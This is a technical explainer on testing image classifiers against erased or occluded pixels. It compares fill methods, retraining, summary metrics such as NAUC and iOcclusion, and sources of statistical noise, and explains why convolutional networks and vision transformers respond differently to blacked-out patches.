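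A bias towards one class matters more when some misclassifications have worse consequences than others. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans and gave the scans to a vision transformer trained to detect tumours. The predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible, and even when the experimenters avoided erasing the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

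### Cars behind grey, smoke, leaves and rubble

Gijzen and colleagues compared plain and natural fills in the car experiment described at the start. They made the masks from Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for generating smooth random patterns, to get connected blobs of a chosen total area. They filled the blobs with either mid-grey (127 in every channel) or pieces of vegetation, smoke or rubble cut from photographs.

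At equal coverage, vegetation and rubble harmed classification more than smoke or grey did. This suggests that strong texture matters more than realism, since smoke is as natural as leaves but much smoother.

Gijzen and colleagues used EigenGrad-CAM to map the image regions that influenced the classifier. They used the same car and mask for every fill, so the fill caused the shift from the car to the leaves or rubble. However, the maps cover only a few example cars, and a highlighted leaf did not necessarily cause the wrong label. The accuracy comparison is stronger evidence because the fills covered equal areas and differed mainly in appearance.

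Filling the erased pixels with plain grey understates how badly this network would classify objects partly hidden by a hedge. Grey is the better fill for measuring how well the network tolerates lost information, although the grey blobs can also cause errors themselves. The drop in accuracy under grey is therefore an upper limit on the damage from missing information, provided that the fill never helps the network guess correctly.

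However, plain fills can also make a test harder. In the comparison by Kassaw and colleagues, one vision transformer was far less accurate when images were occluded by black boxes than by real objects. The CutMix networks also had a much higher index with black rectangles than with patterned ones on CIFAR-10. Whether a plain fill makes a test too easy or too hard seems to depend on the images used to train the model.

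### Comparing several fills

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several fills on identical masks. Every fill hides the same pixels, so any difference between the curves comes from what the fill adds. At each erasure level, the highest curve gives a lower limit on how well the model could do without distraction from the fill, and the gap between the highest and lowest curves shows how much the choice of fill matters. Blur doesn't belong in this comparison because it leaves some of the masked content visible.

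If one model beats another with every fill, the ranking is fairly secure. If the order changes, the experimenter has to decide which fill best matches the intended use. Such reversals are common in the related deletion tests, which grade explanations. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods changed substantially with the fill. They prove that this can happen even for a linear classifier. With a zero fill, a pixel's importance depends on its weight times its value, but when the experimenter adds random noise to the pixel instead, its importance depends only on its weight.

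### Painting in plausible content

Another remedy is to make the fill harder to detect. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes estimating each erased pixel from its neighbours with a linear formula and adding a little noise. A second network, trained to detect filled pixels, did much worse with this fill than with a fixed colour.

Inpainting uses a generative model to replace the erased pixels with realistic content. *IBO* (2024) recommends it for microscope images of tissue, where black patches look nothing like the surroundings. But a good inpainting model may restore what the experimenter wanted to remove. If a wheel is erased from a picture of a car, the model may paint it back in, and the test then measures the classifier and the inpainting model together.

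Picard and colleagues describe a related problem with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the experimenter erases the snow, the inpainting model paints more snow, so the classifier still has the evidence it relies on. If the experimenter erases the dog, the model may fill the gap with snow too, which adds to that evidence. In another example, two very different masks produced nearly the same reconstruction and therefore the same score.

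Picard and colleagues compute a separate fill for each network, an image that brings the activity just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. This fill balanced removing information and staying familiar better than the standard fills did. In a robustness comparison, though, each model would get a different fill, so a difference between the models' curves could come from how well each fill was computed.

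### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's class scores without changing the fill or the network. If z is the list of scores, the corrected list is Wz + b. They choose the matrix W and the list b so that the corrected prediction for an erased image matches the network's prediction for the intact one. With ten classes, W and b contain only 110 adjustable numbers in total.

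They measure bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after erasure:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c) ÷ p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact images that get label c, and q(c) is the same share for images with erased pixels. If half of the intact scans get the label "healthy" and erasure raises this to 90 per cent, the bias is 0.37. The correction often reduced bias at least as much as more demanding remedies did, although retraining worked best on the brain scans. Filling the erased pixels with the mean colour instead of black had inconsistent effects.

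These results suggest that much of the bias is a simple shift in favour of certain classes. They are weaker evidence about robustness, because a classifier that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would have zero bias. Accuracy changed much less than bias did, and Sridhar and colleagues describe it as improved in one place and comparable in another.

### Retraining on erased images

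The most thorough way to make a fill familiar to a network is to train the network on it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to grade methods that rank pixels by importance. They use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top share with the mean colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. They repeat the training five times for each erasure level. A larger drop in accuracy on the altered test images indicates a better ranking.

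Their control experiment shows how much retraining can matter. A convolutional network scored 76.68 per cent on intact ImageNet images and 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images scored 63.53 per cent. About 63 of the 76 lost points therefore can't be due to missing information, because retrained networks of the same design recovered them from the remaining pixels. This is plausible because a tenth of a 224 × 224 image is still about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71 × 71 thumbnail.

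Retraining doesn't make every mask harmless, though. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species after erasing either random pixels or one random rectangle.

| Share of image erased | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

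The vehicle test showed the opposite pattern, with fine specks doing more damage than large shapes to models that had not been retrained. The images and networks differ, but a likely explanation is that fine specks harm a network mainly because they are unfamiliar, whereas a large block removes information that the rest of the picture can't replace.

Retraining makes sense for grading explanations because the question is whether the highlighted pixels carried useful information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation method explained the original network's decisions, not the retrained network's, but they argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The method still has flaws. Song and colleagues found that blurring the importance maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although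 blurring can't add information about the network. Blurring makes the masks more block-like, which lowers accuracy for the reason just described.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett rule out retraining because a robustness test should measure the original network. On images with 90 per cent of their pixels replaced, the original ImageNet network gets 0.5 per cent accuracy, however well a retrained one might do. ROAR also retrains a separate network at each erasure level, so its curve doesn't describe any single model. The curve is more useful as a reference. Its height gives a rough idea of how much usable information remains, and the gap between it and the original network's curve estimates how much accuracy the original network loses because the erased images are unfamiliar.

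That estimate can be too high if the retrained network learns to use the gaps as clues. *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection* (Wąsala, Maasakkers and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in satellite images with real missing pixels. The number of missing pixels was associated with the label, so a model could learn to treat gaps as evidence and miss plumes in images with many of them. Filling the gaps with estimated values reduced the bias without lowering precision or recall. Random masks avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the label, but masks that follow a ranking of important pixels can trace the outline of the object they are supposed to hide.

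## How to read and summarise an erasure curve

After choosing the masks and the fill, the experimenter measures each model's accuracy at each erasure level. Most studies then summarise each model's curve as a single number, and the choice of number can change which model ranks highest.

### The parts of a curve

An erasure curve starts at the clean accuracy, A0. Its early slope is the accuracy lost per percentage point of erasure over the first few levels. Some curves then have a shoulder, a nearly flat stretch before a steeper fall.

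People's accuracy has this shape under other kinds of damage. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, altered photographs in 14 ways, such as noise and blur but not erasure. They asked 7,718 participants to sort the photographs into 16 categories. Accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. A shoulder suggests the intact image held more evidence than the observer needed. A steep start suggests the model relied on whatever the first holes removed, or that the holes themselves interfered with its classification.

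The curve averages over images, so it can't show how any single image fails. If every image failed abruptly but at a different erasure level, the average would still decline smoothly.

When two curves cross, an experimenter who tests a single level can make either model look more robust. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show this for adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes computed to cause an error. They compared four protective training methods on CIFAR-10. When no pixel could change by more than 1 brightness level out of 255, training on attacked images gave the lowest error, 38 per cent, and training with a "robust loss" gave 43 per cent. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, training on attacked images gave the highest error of the four, 92 per cent, and training with the robust loss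 gave 73 per cent. They also checked 22 recent conference papers on adversarial robustness and found that 12 reported results for only one limit on the size of the changes.

Differences between models have to shrink towards the right end, where every curve reaches the chance level, c.

The curve also has a ceiling, the accuracy of the best possible observer:

ceiling(p) = average over images of the highest probability that any class has, given the visible pixels

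No model can beat this ceiling on average, but the probabilities are unknown, so Kassaw and colleagues used people's accuracy as an estimate. People's accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points between clear and heavily occluded images, and that of the best model, Swin with Mixup, fell by 16.8. If people were at the ceiling, only about 2 points of Swin's loss would be avoidable. To check whether unfamiliar class names were holding people back, Kassaw and colleagues rescored all the answers with broader categories, merging "parrot" and "poultry" into "bird", for example. The gap between people and the model hardly changed.

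People can fall short of the ceiling, so the human curve is better read as a lower limit on it. Shen and colleagues found three networks that outperformed human participants under very heavy Gaussian noise, though the participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

### Drops and retained shares

At a single erasure level, there are three common ways to compare a model with its own clean accuracy:

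absolute drop = A0 − A(p)

retained share = A(p) ÷ A0

chance-corrected share = (A(p) − c) ÷ (A0 − c)

They can produce three different rankings. Suppose three models sort images into ten equally common classes, so that c is 10 per cent.

| Model | A0 | A(p) | Absolute drop | Retained share | Chance-corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 67% | 63% |
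| Middling | 60% | 36% | 24 points | 60% | 52% |
| Weak | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 70% | 40% |

The weak model has the smallest drop because its accuracy was low to begin with. It also has the largest retained share, because guessing alone would give most of its 14 per cent. It ranks last only on the chance-corrected share.

The correction has a simple interpretation. Suppose a model recognises a share k of the images and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

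A = k + (1 − k)c

so k = (A − c) ÷ (1 − c). Dividing k at level p by k at level 0 cancels the 1 − c and leaves the chance-corrected share, which is the fraction of the model's recognised images that it still recognises. The model doesn't have to guess evenly. If it calls every unrecognised image a truck, it is still right at the chance level, provided that the classes are equally common among those images. The correction matters most with few classes. On ImageNet, where c is 0.1 per cent, it changes almost nothing.

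### Area and NAUC

Area summarises the whole curve. Between each pair of neighbouring levels, the experimenter takes the average of the two accuracies, and then averages these values over all the steps. With levels from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, this gives

area = (½A(0) + A(5) + A(10) + … + A(95) + ½A(100)) ÷ 20

The plain area under the curve is the mean accuracy over all levels, with the two end points given half weight. Gijzen and colleagues use this area as their main score. Their method greys out the occluder and chooses a model to suit the amount of occlusion. It raised the area by 23.7 over a model trained on unobstructed cars.

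NAUC is the area divided by A0. Van Woerden and colleagues print it as

NAUC = (1 ÷ A0) × (1 ÷ (n − 1)) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) ÷ 2, with i running from 0 to n − 1

If n is the number of levels, 21, the sum should stop at n − 2, because its last term currently uses the accuracy at 105 per cent erasure. If n is the number of steps, the sum is right but should be divided by n.

A NAUC of 1 means perfect robustness, with the same accuracy at every erasure level. No useful model can reach it, because at 100 per cent erasure there is nothing left to recognise. A model that kept all its accuracy up to 95 per cent erasure and then fell to chance would score about 0.98.

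The bottom of the scale moves with clean accuracy. With 18 equally common vehicle classes, c is 5.6 per cent. Suppose a model falls to chance at the first step, with 5 per cent of the image erased, and stays there. Its NAUC is

(½A0 + 19½ × c) ÷ (20 × A0) = 0.025 + 0.975 × c ÷ A0

That is 0.18 if A0 is 34.8 per cent, and 0.08 if A0 is 93.3 per cent. Both models are useless once any pixels are erased, but the one with lower clean accuracy scores more than twice as high. Subtracting c from every accuracy before calculating NAUC gives both models a score of 0.025.

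Subtracting chance can also widen a real gap. Under the snow pattern, the convolutional CLIP model and the transformer with the same clean accuracy had NAUCs of 38.2 and 60.0 per cent, which Van Woerden and colleagues call a 57 per cent relative improvement. With chance subtracted, the values are about 26 and 52 per cent, so the transformer retained about twice as much of its above-chance accuracy.

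Area also gives every erasure level equal weight, though other weightings are possible. Shen and colleagues, who also use an area, point out that heavy snow could count for more when testing a system that will work in the Arctic. Testing at only a few levels implicitly gives more weight to the parts of the range where those levels fall. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of damaged photographs, uses five fixed strengths for each kind of damage, and its images with Gaussian noise lie almost entirely in the more damaged half of the range that Shen and colleagues cover. Two versions of one network had almost the same accuracy on those images but different areas over the full range.

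When the human and model curves cross, Shen and colleagues compare them with two numbers. The first is found by dividing the area by which people lead the model by the area under the human curve, then subtracting the result from 1. The second is the area by which the model leads people, divided by the area under the model's curve. Under one type of noise, the larger of two related transformers did better on the first number and the smaller did better on the second. The larger one stayed closer to people for most of the range but fell well below the smaller one under the heaviest damage, a reversal that a single area would have averaged out.

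### A better model with a lower score

The difference between area and NAUC matters in the fine-tuning experiment by Van Woerden and colleagues. They tested one CLIP model in three forms. The zero-shot form had no training on the vehicle pictures. For the linear probe, they froze the part of the network that turns images into vectors and trained only a new final layer, on 16 pictures per class. For the fully tuned form, they updated all the weights. The first, second and fourth rows of the table are their figures for snow, and the other rows are calculated from these.

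| | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fully tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 55.6% | 84.0% | 93.3% |
| NAUC | 54.0% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Mean accuracy over all levels (NAUC × A0) | 30.0% | 30.2% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy with 30% of the image erased | 49.1% | 43.1% | not stated |
| NAUC with chance subtracted | 49% | 31% | 41% |

(The paper's abstract gives the linear probe's clean accuracy as 88.0 per cent, but its text and table agree on 84.0.)

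The zero-shot model ranks first by NAUC, followed by the fully tuned model and then the linear probe. But the fully tuned model is far ahead by mean accuracy, and the other two are level. Subtracting chance accuracy leaves the NAUC order unchanged, so the two measures still disagree.

The fully tuned model is the clearest example of a lower NAUC without a loss of accuracy. Van Woerden and colleagues report that it was at least as accurate as the zero-shot model at every erasure level, so it is the better choice for accuracy. Its NAUC is lower because tuning produced a relative gain of 68 per cent in clean accuracy but only 38 per cent in mean accuracy. NAUC falls whenever clean accuracy rises by a larger proportion than mean accuracy, even if accuracy does not drop at any erasure level. Van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge this when they attribute the model's lower robustness to how robustness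 is defined.

The linear probe also has a weakness. It starts 28.4 points above the zero-shot model but is 6 points below it with 30 per cent of the image erased, so the curves cross before that level. Between 0 and 30 per cent, the probe loses about 1.4 points of accuracy for each percentage point erased, and the zero-shot model loses about 0.2. The areas under the two curves are nearly equal because the probe's early lead offsets its later deficit, so comparing the areas doesn't show this difference.

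The gap between these two models must come from the last step, because their early and middle layers are identical and produce the same vector for the same damaged picture. One model compares that vector with class names, while the other applies weights fitted to a few hundred pictures without added occlusion. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that robustness to occlusion arises mainly in the early and middle layers, and that a linear probe can't restore what is lost there, but this can't explain a gap between models that share those layers.

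Which of the two is better depends on how often something blocks the view. Suppose that a share q of the pictures are clear and that snow covers 30 per cent of each of the others. The probe has the higher overall accuracy if

84.0q + 43.1(1 − q) > 55.6q + 49.1(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 17 per cent. A user who knows roughly how much occlusion to expect can do this calculation from the curve, but not from a NAUC.

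The disagreement extends beyond snow. Averaged over all five grey patterns in the study, the zero-shot model has the highest NAUC but the lowest mean accuracy. The zero-shot, probe and fully tuned models have NAUCs of 65.1, 57.7 and 62.9 per cent. Multiplying these by clean accuracy gives mean accuracies of 36.2, 48.5 and 58.7 per cent.

### The half-distortion point

One could also ask how much damage it takes to halve a model's accuracy. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, a benchmark for adversarial attacks, found that accuracy under attack closely follows an exponential decay:

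A(D) = A0 × e^(−λD)

Here D is the size of the attacker's change to the image and λ is the rate of decay. The half-distortion point is the value of D at which accuracy falls to A0 ÷ 2, which is ln 2 ÷ λ. It is reported alongside clean accuracy, not merged with it, so readers can see both the gain in robustness and the loss of clean accuracy. A standard 50-layer convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 77.9 per cent and a half-distortion of 2.77 under attacks that had access only to its output labels. A version trained on attacked images had a clean accuracy of 60.8 per cent and a half-distortion of 9.88.

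The exponential formula doesn't transfer to erasure. It falls towards zero, which is right for an attacker who can eventually make any image fail, but erasure only lowers accuracy to c. An exponential also falls fastest at the start, so it has no shoulder. The zero-shot CLIP model kept 88 per cent of its accuracy with 30 per cent of the image erased, and an exponential through that point would reach half accuracy at an erasure level of 167 per cent.

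The experimenter should read an erasure curve's half-way point off the measured values. The linear probe had 43.1 per cent accuracy at 30 per cent erasure, and half of its clean accuracy is 42.0 per cent, so its half-way point is probably just above 30 per cent erasure. If the target is half-way between clean accuracy and chance, which is 44.8 per cent, the point lies just below 30 per cent erasure. The half-way point is easy to understand and doesn't depend on accuracy at extreme erasure levels, but two curves with the same half-way point can differ everywhere else.

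### iOcclusion

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett proposed a measure that also uses the training images. They wanted to remove the effects of the fill's appearance and the model's general quality on raw accuracy. To show the effect of general quality, they tested the same models on "typical" and "tail" images from CIFAR-100. A tail image is one that a model classifies correctly only if a particular image was in its training set. Accuracy declined at the same rate in both groups as the images were covered, but it started higher on the typical images. Raw accuracy under occlusion was therefore much higher for the typical images, which makes the models look more robust on them.

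Their measure, iOcclusion, compares the gap between training and test accuracy before and after erasure:

iOcclusion(p) = |A_train(p) − A_test(p)| ÷ |A_train(0) − A_test(0)|

They expect a robust model to keep recognising its training images when a small part of each is erased, which preserves the gap. A fragile model should fail on both sets, which closes it. Erasing pixels the same way in both sets should also cancel much of the harm done by the fill. In their tests, the score was about the same for typical and tail images, and for black and patterned fills.

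On CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of each image erased, the scores were 0.21 for basic training, 0.57 for Mixup, 1.09 for CutMix and 1.46 for FMix. Raw accuracy gives the same order. The network trained with three fixed mask shapes scored 1.20, between CutMix and FMix, and the paper uses this result to argue that raw accuracy is an unfair measure of that network's robustness.

Whether the claim holds depends on what a score above 1 means. If g is the gap on intact images, and erasure lowers training accuracy by d_train and test accuracy by d_test, the formula becomes

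iOcclusion = |1 + (d_test − d_train) ÷ g|

Only the difference between the two losses matters, not how large each one is. For example, four hypothetical models could all have 100 per cent training accuracy and 95 per cent test accuracy on intact images.

| Effect of erasure | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | iOcclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 95% | 1 |
| 40 points lost on both sets | 60% | 55% | 1 |
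| 10 points lost on test images only | 100% | 85% | 3 |
| 10 points lost on training images, 5 on test images | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A higher score does not always mean a better model. A model that erasure doesn't affect scores 1, and so does a model that loses 40 points. A model that loses only test accuracy scores 3, and the model with the second-best test accuracy scores 0.

The actual gaps behind the scores follow the same pattern. This table gives the difference between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

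| Training | Intact | 10% erased | 30% erased | 50% erased | 90% erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 5.47 | 4.66 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Mixup | 4.70 | 5.43 | 2.68 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| CutMix | 4.60 | 6.96 | 5.49 | 3.78 | 0.09 |
| FMix | 4.58 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 5.07 | 0.05 |

For Mixup, CutMix and FMix, the gap between training and test accuracy grows when the first 10 per cent of pixels is erased, so test accuracy must have fallen faster. For FMix the gap is still larger at 30 per cent, so the score improves as more pixels are erased. The network with three mask shapes scored 1.20, so it lost slightly more accuracy on test images than on training images, but both losses could still be large.

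iOcclusion works best in the extreme case where a network can only memorise its training images. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested this case by training networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Test accuracy was at chance, about 10 per cent, with or without occlusion for both basic and FMix training. With half of each image covered, however, iOcclusion was 15 per cent for basic training and 48 per cent for FMix. When test accuracy stays at c, the formula reduces to the chance-corrected share, measured on the training images, so it is a sensible measure of how much accuracy on the memorised images a network keeps after erasure.

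The measure also requires the training images, and a zero-shot model has no labelled training set for the task. The gap on intact images must be well above zero, or small random changes in it will swing the ratio. On a dataset of photographs with and without hard hats, the score for basic training was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across training runs. The main version takes its masks from a map of each network's important regions, so different models lose different pixels.

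### How much of a difference is noise

A test set is a sample of the images that the experimenter could have used. If a model labels a share A of n independent images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

standard error = √(A(1 − A) ÷ n)

At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, the size of each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and about 2.2 points for the roughly 540 vehicle images.

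Random masks add a second source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources for language models, which can give a different answer each time they see the same question. An image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same input, but drawing a new mask has a similar effect:

total variance = variance between images + average variance between masks for the same image

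Suppose that, at a given erasure level, a third of the vehicle images are recognised under every mask, a third under no mask, and a third under half of the masks. With one mask per image, the standard error is 2.2 points. Averaging five masks per image reduces it to 1.8, but getting it below about 1.76 requires more images, however many masks are used.

Giving every model identical masks on identical images is not only fairer but usually makes the comparison more precise. When two models face the same items, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is

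√((d − δ²) ÷ n)

where δ is the difference and d is the share of images that exactly one of them gets right. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, add no noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the general condition: the paired error is smaller than the unpaired one if the two models tend to find the same items hard.

At 30 per cent erasure, the zero-shot CLIP model led the linear probe by 6.0 points. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about half the images, and the standard error would be 3.0 points, which would make the lead borderline. The two models share most of their layers, so that proportion, d, is probably smaller. If d were 25 per cent, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the lead would be fairly convincing. Van Woerden and colleagues fixed their random seeds, so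 the models probably faced the same masks, but the paper doesn't give d.

Estimating the error in a summary of the whole curve takes more care, because results for the same image are related. Testing 540 images at 21 levels produces 11,340 labels, but a tank that is hard to recognise at 20 per cent erasure will probably be hard at 25. Treating related results as independent can badly understate the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times larger on language-model tests once related questions are grouped. For the area, the experimenter can average each image's results over all levels, then calculate the standard error from the 540 averages. For NAUC, which is a ratio, a simpler method is to draw 540 images at random with replacement, keep all 21 results for each, recalculate NAUC, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. The 26,400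 test images in the real-occlusion dataset of Kassaw and colleagues need similar grouping, because they show only about a thousand different objects.

The random seed used in training is a third source of error. It matters little on intact images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points in test accuracy. Most of that variation was luck with the particular test images, and seeds that did well on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other. The best and worst runs still differed by 1.4 points, and *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) concludes from 500 runs that the seed alone can explain a difference of half a point.

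Jordan found that training runs do differ in real quality when the test data differ from the training data, as erased images do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that perform equally well on ordinary test data but differently under stress tests because of their random seeds. In Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's CIFAR-10 tests with patterned rectangles over 30 per cent of each image, five CutMix networks averaged 76.6 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and five FMix networks averaged 78.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error from sampling 10,000 test images is only about 0.4 points, so nearly all the variation among the CutMix networks came from training. With five runs, the standard error of the CutMix average is 2.8 points, so we can't tell from these data which method is better.

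The number of training runs a comparison needs depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two finished models can test just those two and ignore seeds. To claim that one architecture or training method tolerates erasure better than another, researchers need to train several networks of each kind with different seeds and measure the variation between them at every erasure level. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point for medical imaging, where an earlier analysis had estimated that 86 per cent of classification papers had a more than 5 per cent chance of making a false claim of superiority, even before accounting for variation between seeds.

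## Why convolutional networks and transformers give different curves

Much of the gap in measured occlusion robustness between vision transformers and older convolutional networks comes from how the older networks react to black squares. Experiments showed this after reproducing the gap found with PatchDrop, the 2021 test by Naseer and colleagues. Researchers often describe transformers as far more robust to occlusion, largely because of PatchDrop. Newer convolutional networks have much better curves, although some transformers still lead at high erasure levels.

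### The PatchDrop results

Naseer and colleagues erased patches from the same 14 × 14 grid that their transformers use for tokens. On the full ImageNet test set, they removed patches either at random or in order of foreground information, starting with the most (salient removal) or the least (non-salient removal). They ranked the patches with DINO, a transformer trained without labels whose attention tends to be concentrated on the main object. In the two ranked versions, the erasure level is the percentage of foreground information removed, not the percentage of pixels. Half of this information may lie in a tenth of the image, so the same erasure level can mean very different amounts of erased area in the three versions.

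The main comparison was between ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network with 23 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. With a random 50 per cent of the patches erased, ResNet-50 scored 0.1 per cent and DeiT-S scored 70 per cent. The larger DeiT-B fell only from 81.7 to 75.5 per cent at that level, and still scored 37 per cent with 90 per cent of the patches erased. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional network, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but worse than even the smallest DeiT.

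Naseer and colleagues found the same pattern when they correlated each network's final features for an intact image with those for the same image missing patches.

| Patches dropped | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ViT-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The 2015 digit experiments showed that stable features don't guarantee correct labels, but a correlation of 0.13 means that little of the original representation is left.

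### A score at chance with half the image visible

With half of every picture still visible, ResNet-50 scored 0.1 per cent, which is chance level on ImageNet. Missing information can't explain this, because a convolutional network in the retraining experiment by Hooker and colleagues reached 63.5 per cent accuracy from a tenth of the pixels.

Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues shows this without hiding any of the picture. They shrank each image to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 square. Black then covered 67 per cent of the input, but the image lost only fine detail. DeiT-S scored 62.9 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 5.4 per cent, though the smaller size of the object may account for some of ResNet-50's loss.

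ResNet-50 is far more vulnerable to losing features early in the network than late. Zeroing 25 per cent of the input to the first main block reduced accuracy to 0.14 per cent, while zeroing 75 per cent of the features just before the final averaging step left accuracy at 73.6 per cent. The final features are therefore highly redundant, and the damage happens when later layers process the disturbed output of earlier ones.

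Jain and colleagues blacked out 16 × 16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet images and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. These errors are a clear case of missingness bias, since a grid of black squares looks like a crossword.

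ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. If lost content caused the errors, removing these patches should have done little harm. The researchers also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how closely each new label was related to the original one. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the new labels were already largely unrelated to the picture.

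In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that removing random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most salient patches first. The salient patches contain more evidence about the object, but they tend to lie together, and one black region looks less like a maze than scattered black squares do.

ResNet-50's predictions became much more stable when Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. The same kind of retraining hardly changed their transformer, ViT-S. ResNet-50's bias therefore comes partly from its training images, and convolution doesn't make it inevitable.

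### Removing a patch without painting over it

Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ResNet-50 but dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, so their main figures make the transformer look better than a direct comparison would. To drop tokens, they cut the image into patches as usual, added the position information, and then deleted the tokens for the erased patches before the first attention layer. The rest of the network processes a shorter list of tokens, which keep their original positions. Since no fill value replaces the erased patches, the transformer has no blacked-out squares to misclassify as a crossword.

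A transformer can run on the shorter list because attention can mix any number of tokens:

output for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here vⱼ is the content of token j, and sᵢⱼ is a score for its relevance to token i. Suppose half the tokens are blank. If they get the same scores as the visible ones, they make up half the mixture. If their scores are lower by 3, their share falls below 5 per cent. Dropping them reduces their share to zero. A convolution's fixed weights can't adjust like this, so a black square always enters the sum in full.

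Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to this flexibility. Their attention maps support this explanation, since the early layers of DeiT-B attend to the whole image and the later layers mostly to the visible parts. But the maps alone don't establish that this shift in attention keeps the label correct.

A better test is to compare blacking out patches with dropping their tokens on the same transformer. If attention already removed all influence of the blacked-out patches, dropping their tokens would make no difference. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S with blacked-out patches had much less missingness bias than ResNet-50, and that dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Attention therefore reduces the patches' influence but doesn't eliminate it.

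Balasubramanian and Feizi built a rough equivalent for convolutional networks, called layer masking. It needs no retraining, and at each convolutional layer it works as follows:

1. Set the erased positions to zero, then fill a border inside each hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, until the border is as wide as the kernel.
2. Apply the convolution, which now meets no sharp edge at the hole.
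3. Keep every output that depends on at least one visible position, and treat the rest as erased in the next layer.

At the end, the network averages its features over the visible positions only. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages over the blank positions too.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept more than 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a random half of its 16 × 16 patches removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a version of ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches, and they don't specify in their introduction which version reached this figure. But they report that layer masking made ResNet-50 much more robust than blacking or greying out the patches did. Most of the collapse in PatchDrop must therefore come from the black squares rather than the loss of the content they hide. DeiT was still more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking, so the fill doesn't explain the whole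 gap between the two models.

### What the transformers had practised

DeiT and ResNet-50 also differed in their training. According to *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), the default training for DeiT-S uses Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies random changes of colour and geometry, while the standard training for ResNet-50 uses none of these. DeiT's standard recipe also includes random erasing, which overwrites a rectangle in about a quarter of the training images. Unlike ResNet-50, DeiT had therefore been trained on damaged images before it was tested with PatchDrop.

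*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* reports that CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.4 percentage points under an attack that pastes misleading patches of texture onto the image. This attack misleads the classifier as well as hiding content, so the size of the gain may differ for black squares.

Separating the effect of architecture from that of augmentation requires training both networks with the same augmentation. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S with only random crops and horizontal flips, and ViT-S was still far more stable, even with blacked-out patches. Heavy augmentation is therefore not necessary for the gap, although the two networks followed different training schedules, which could have contributed.

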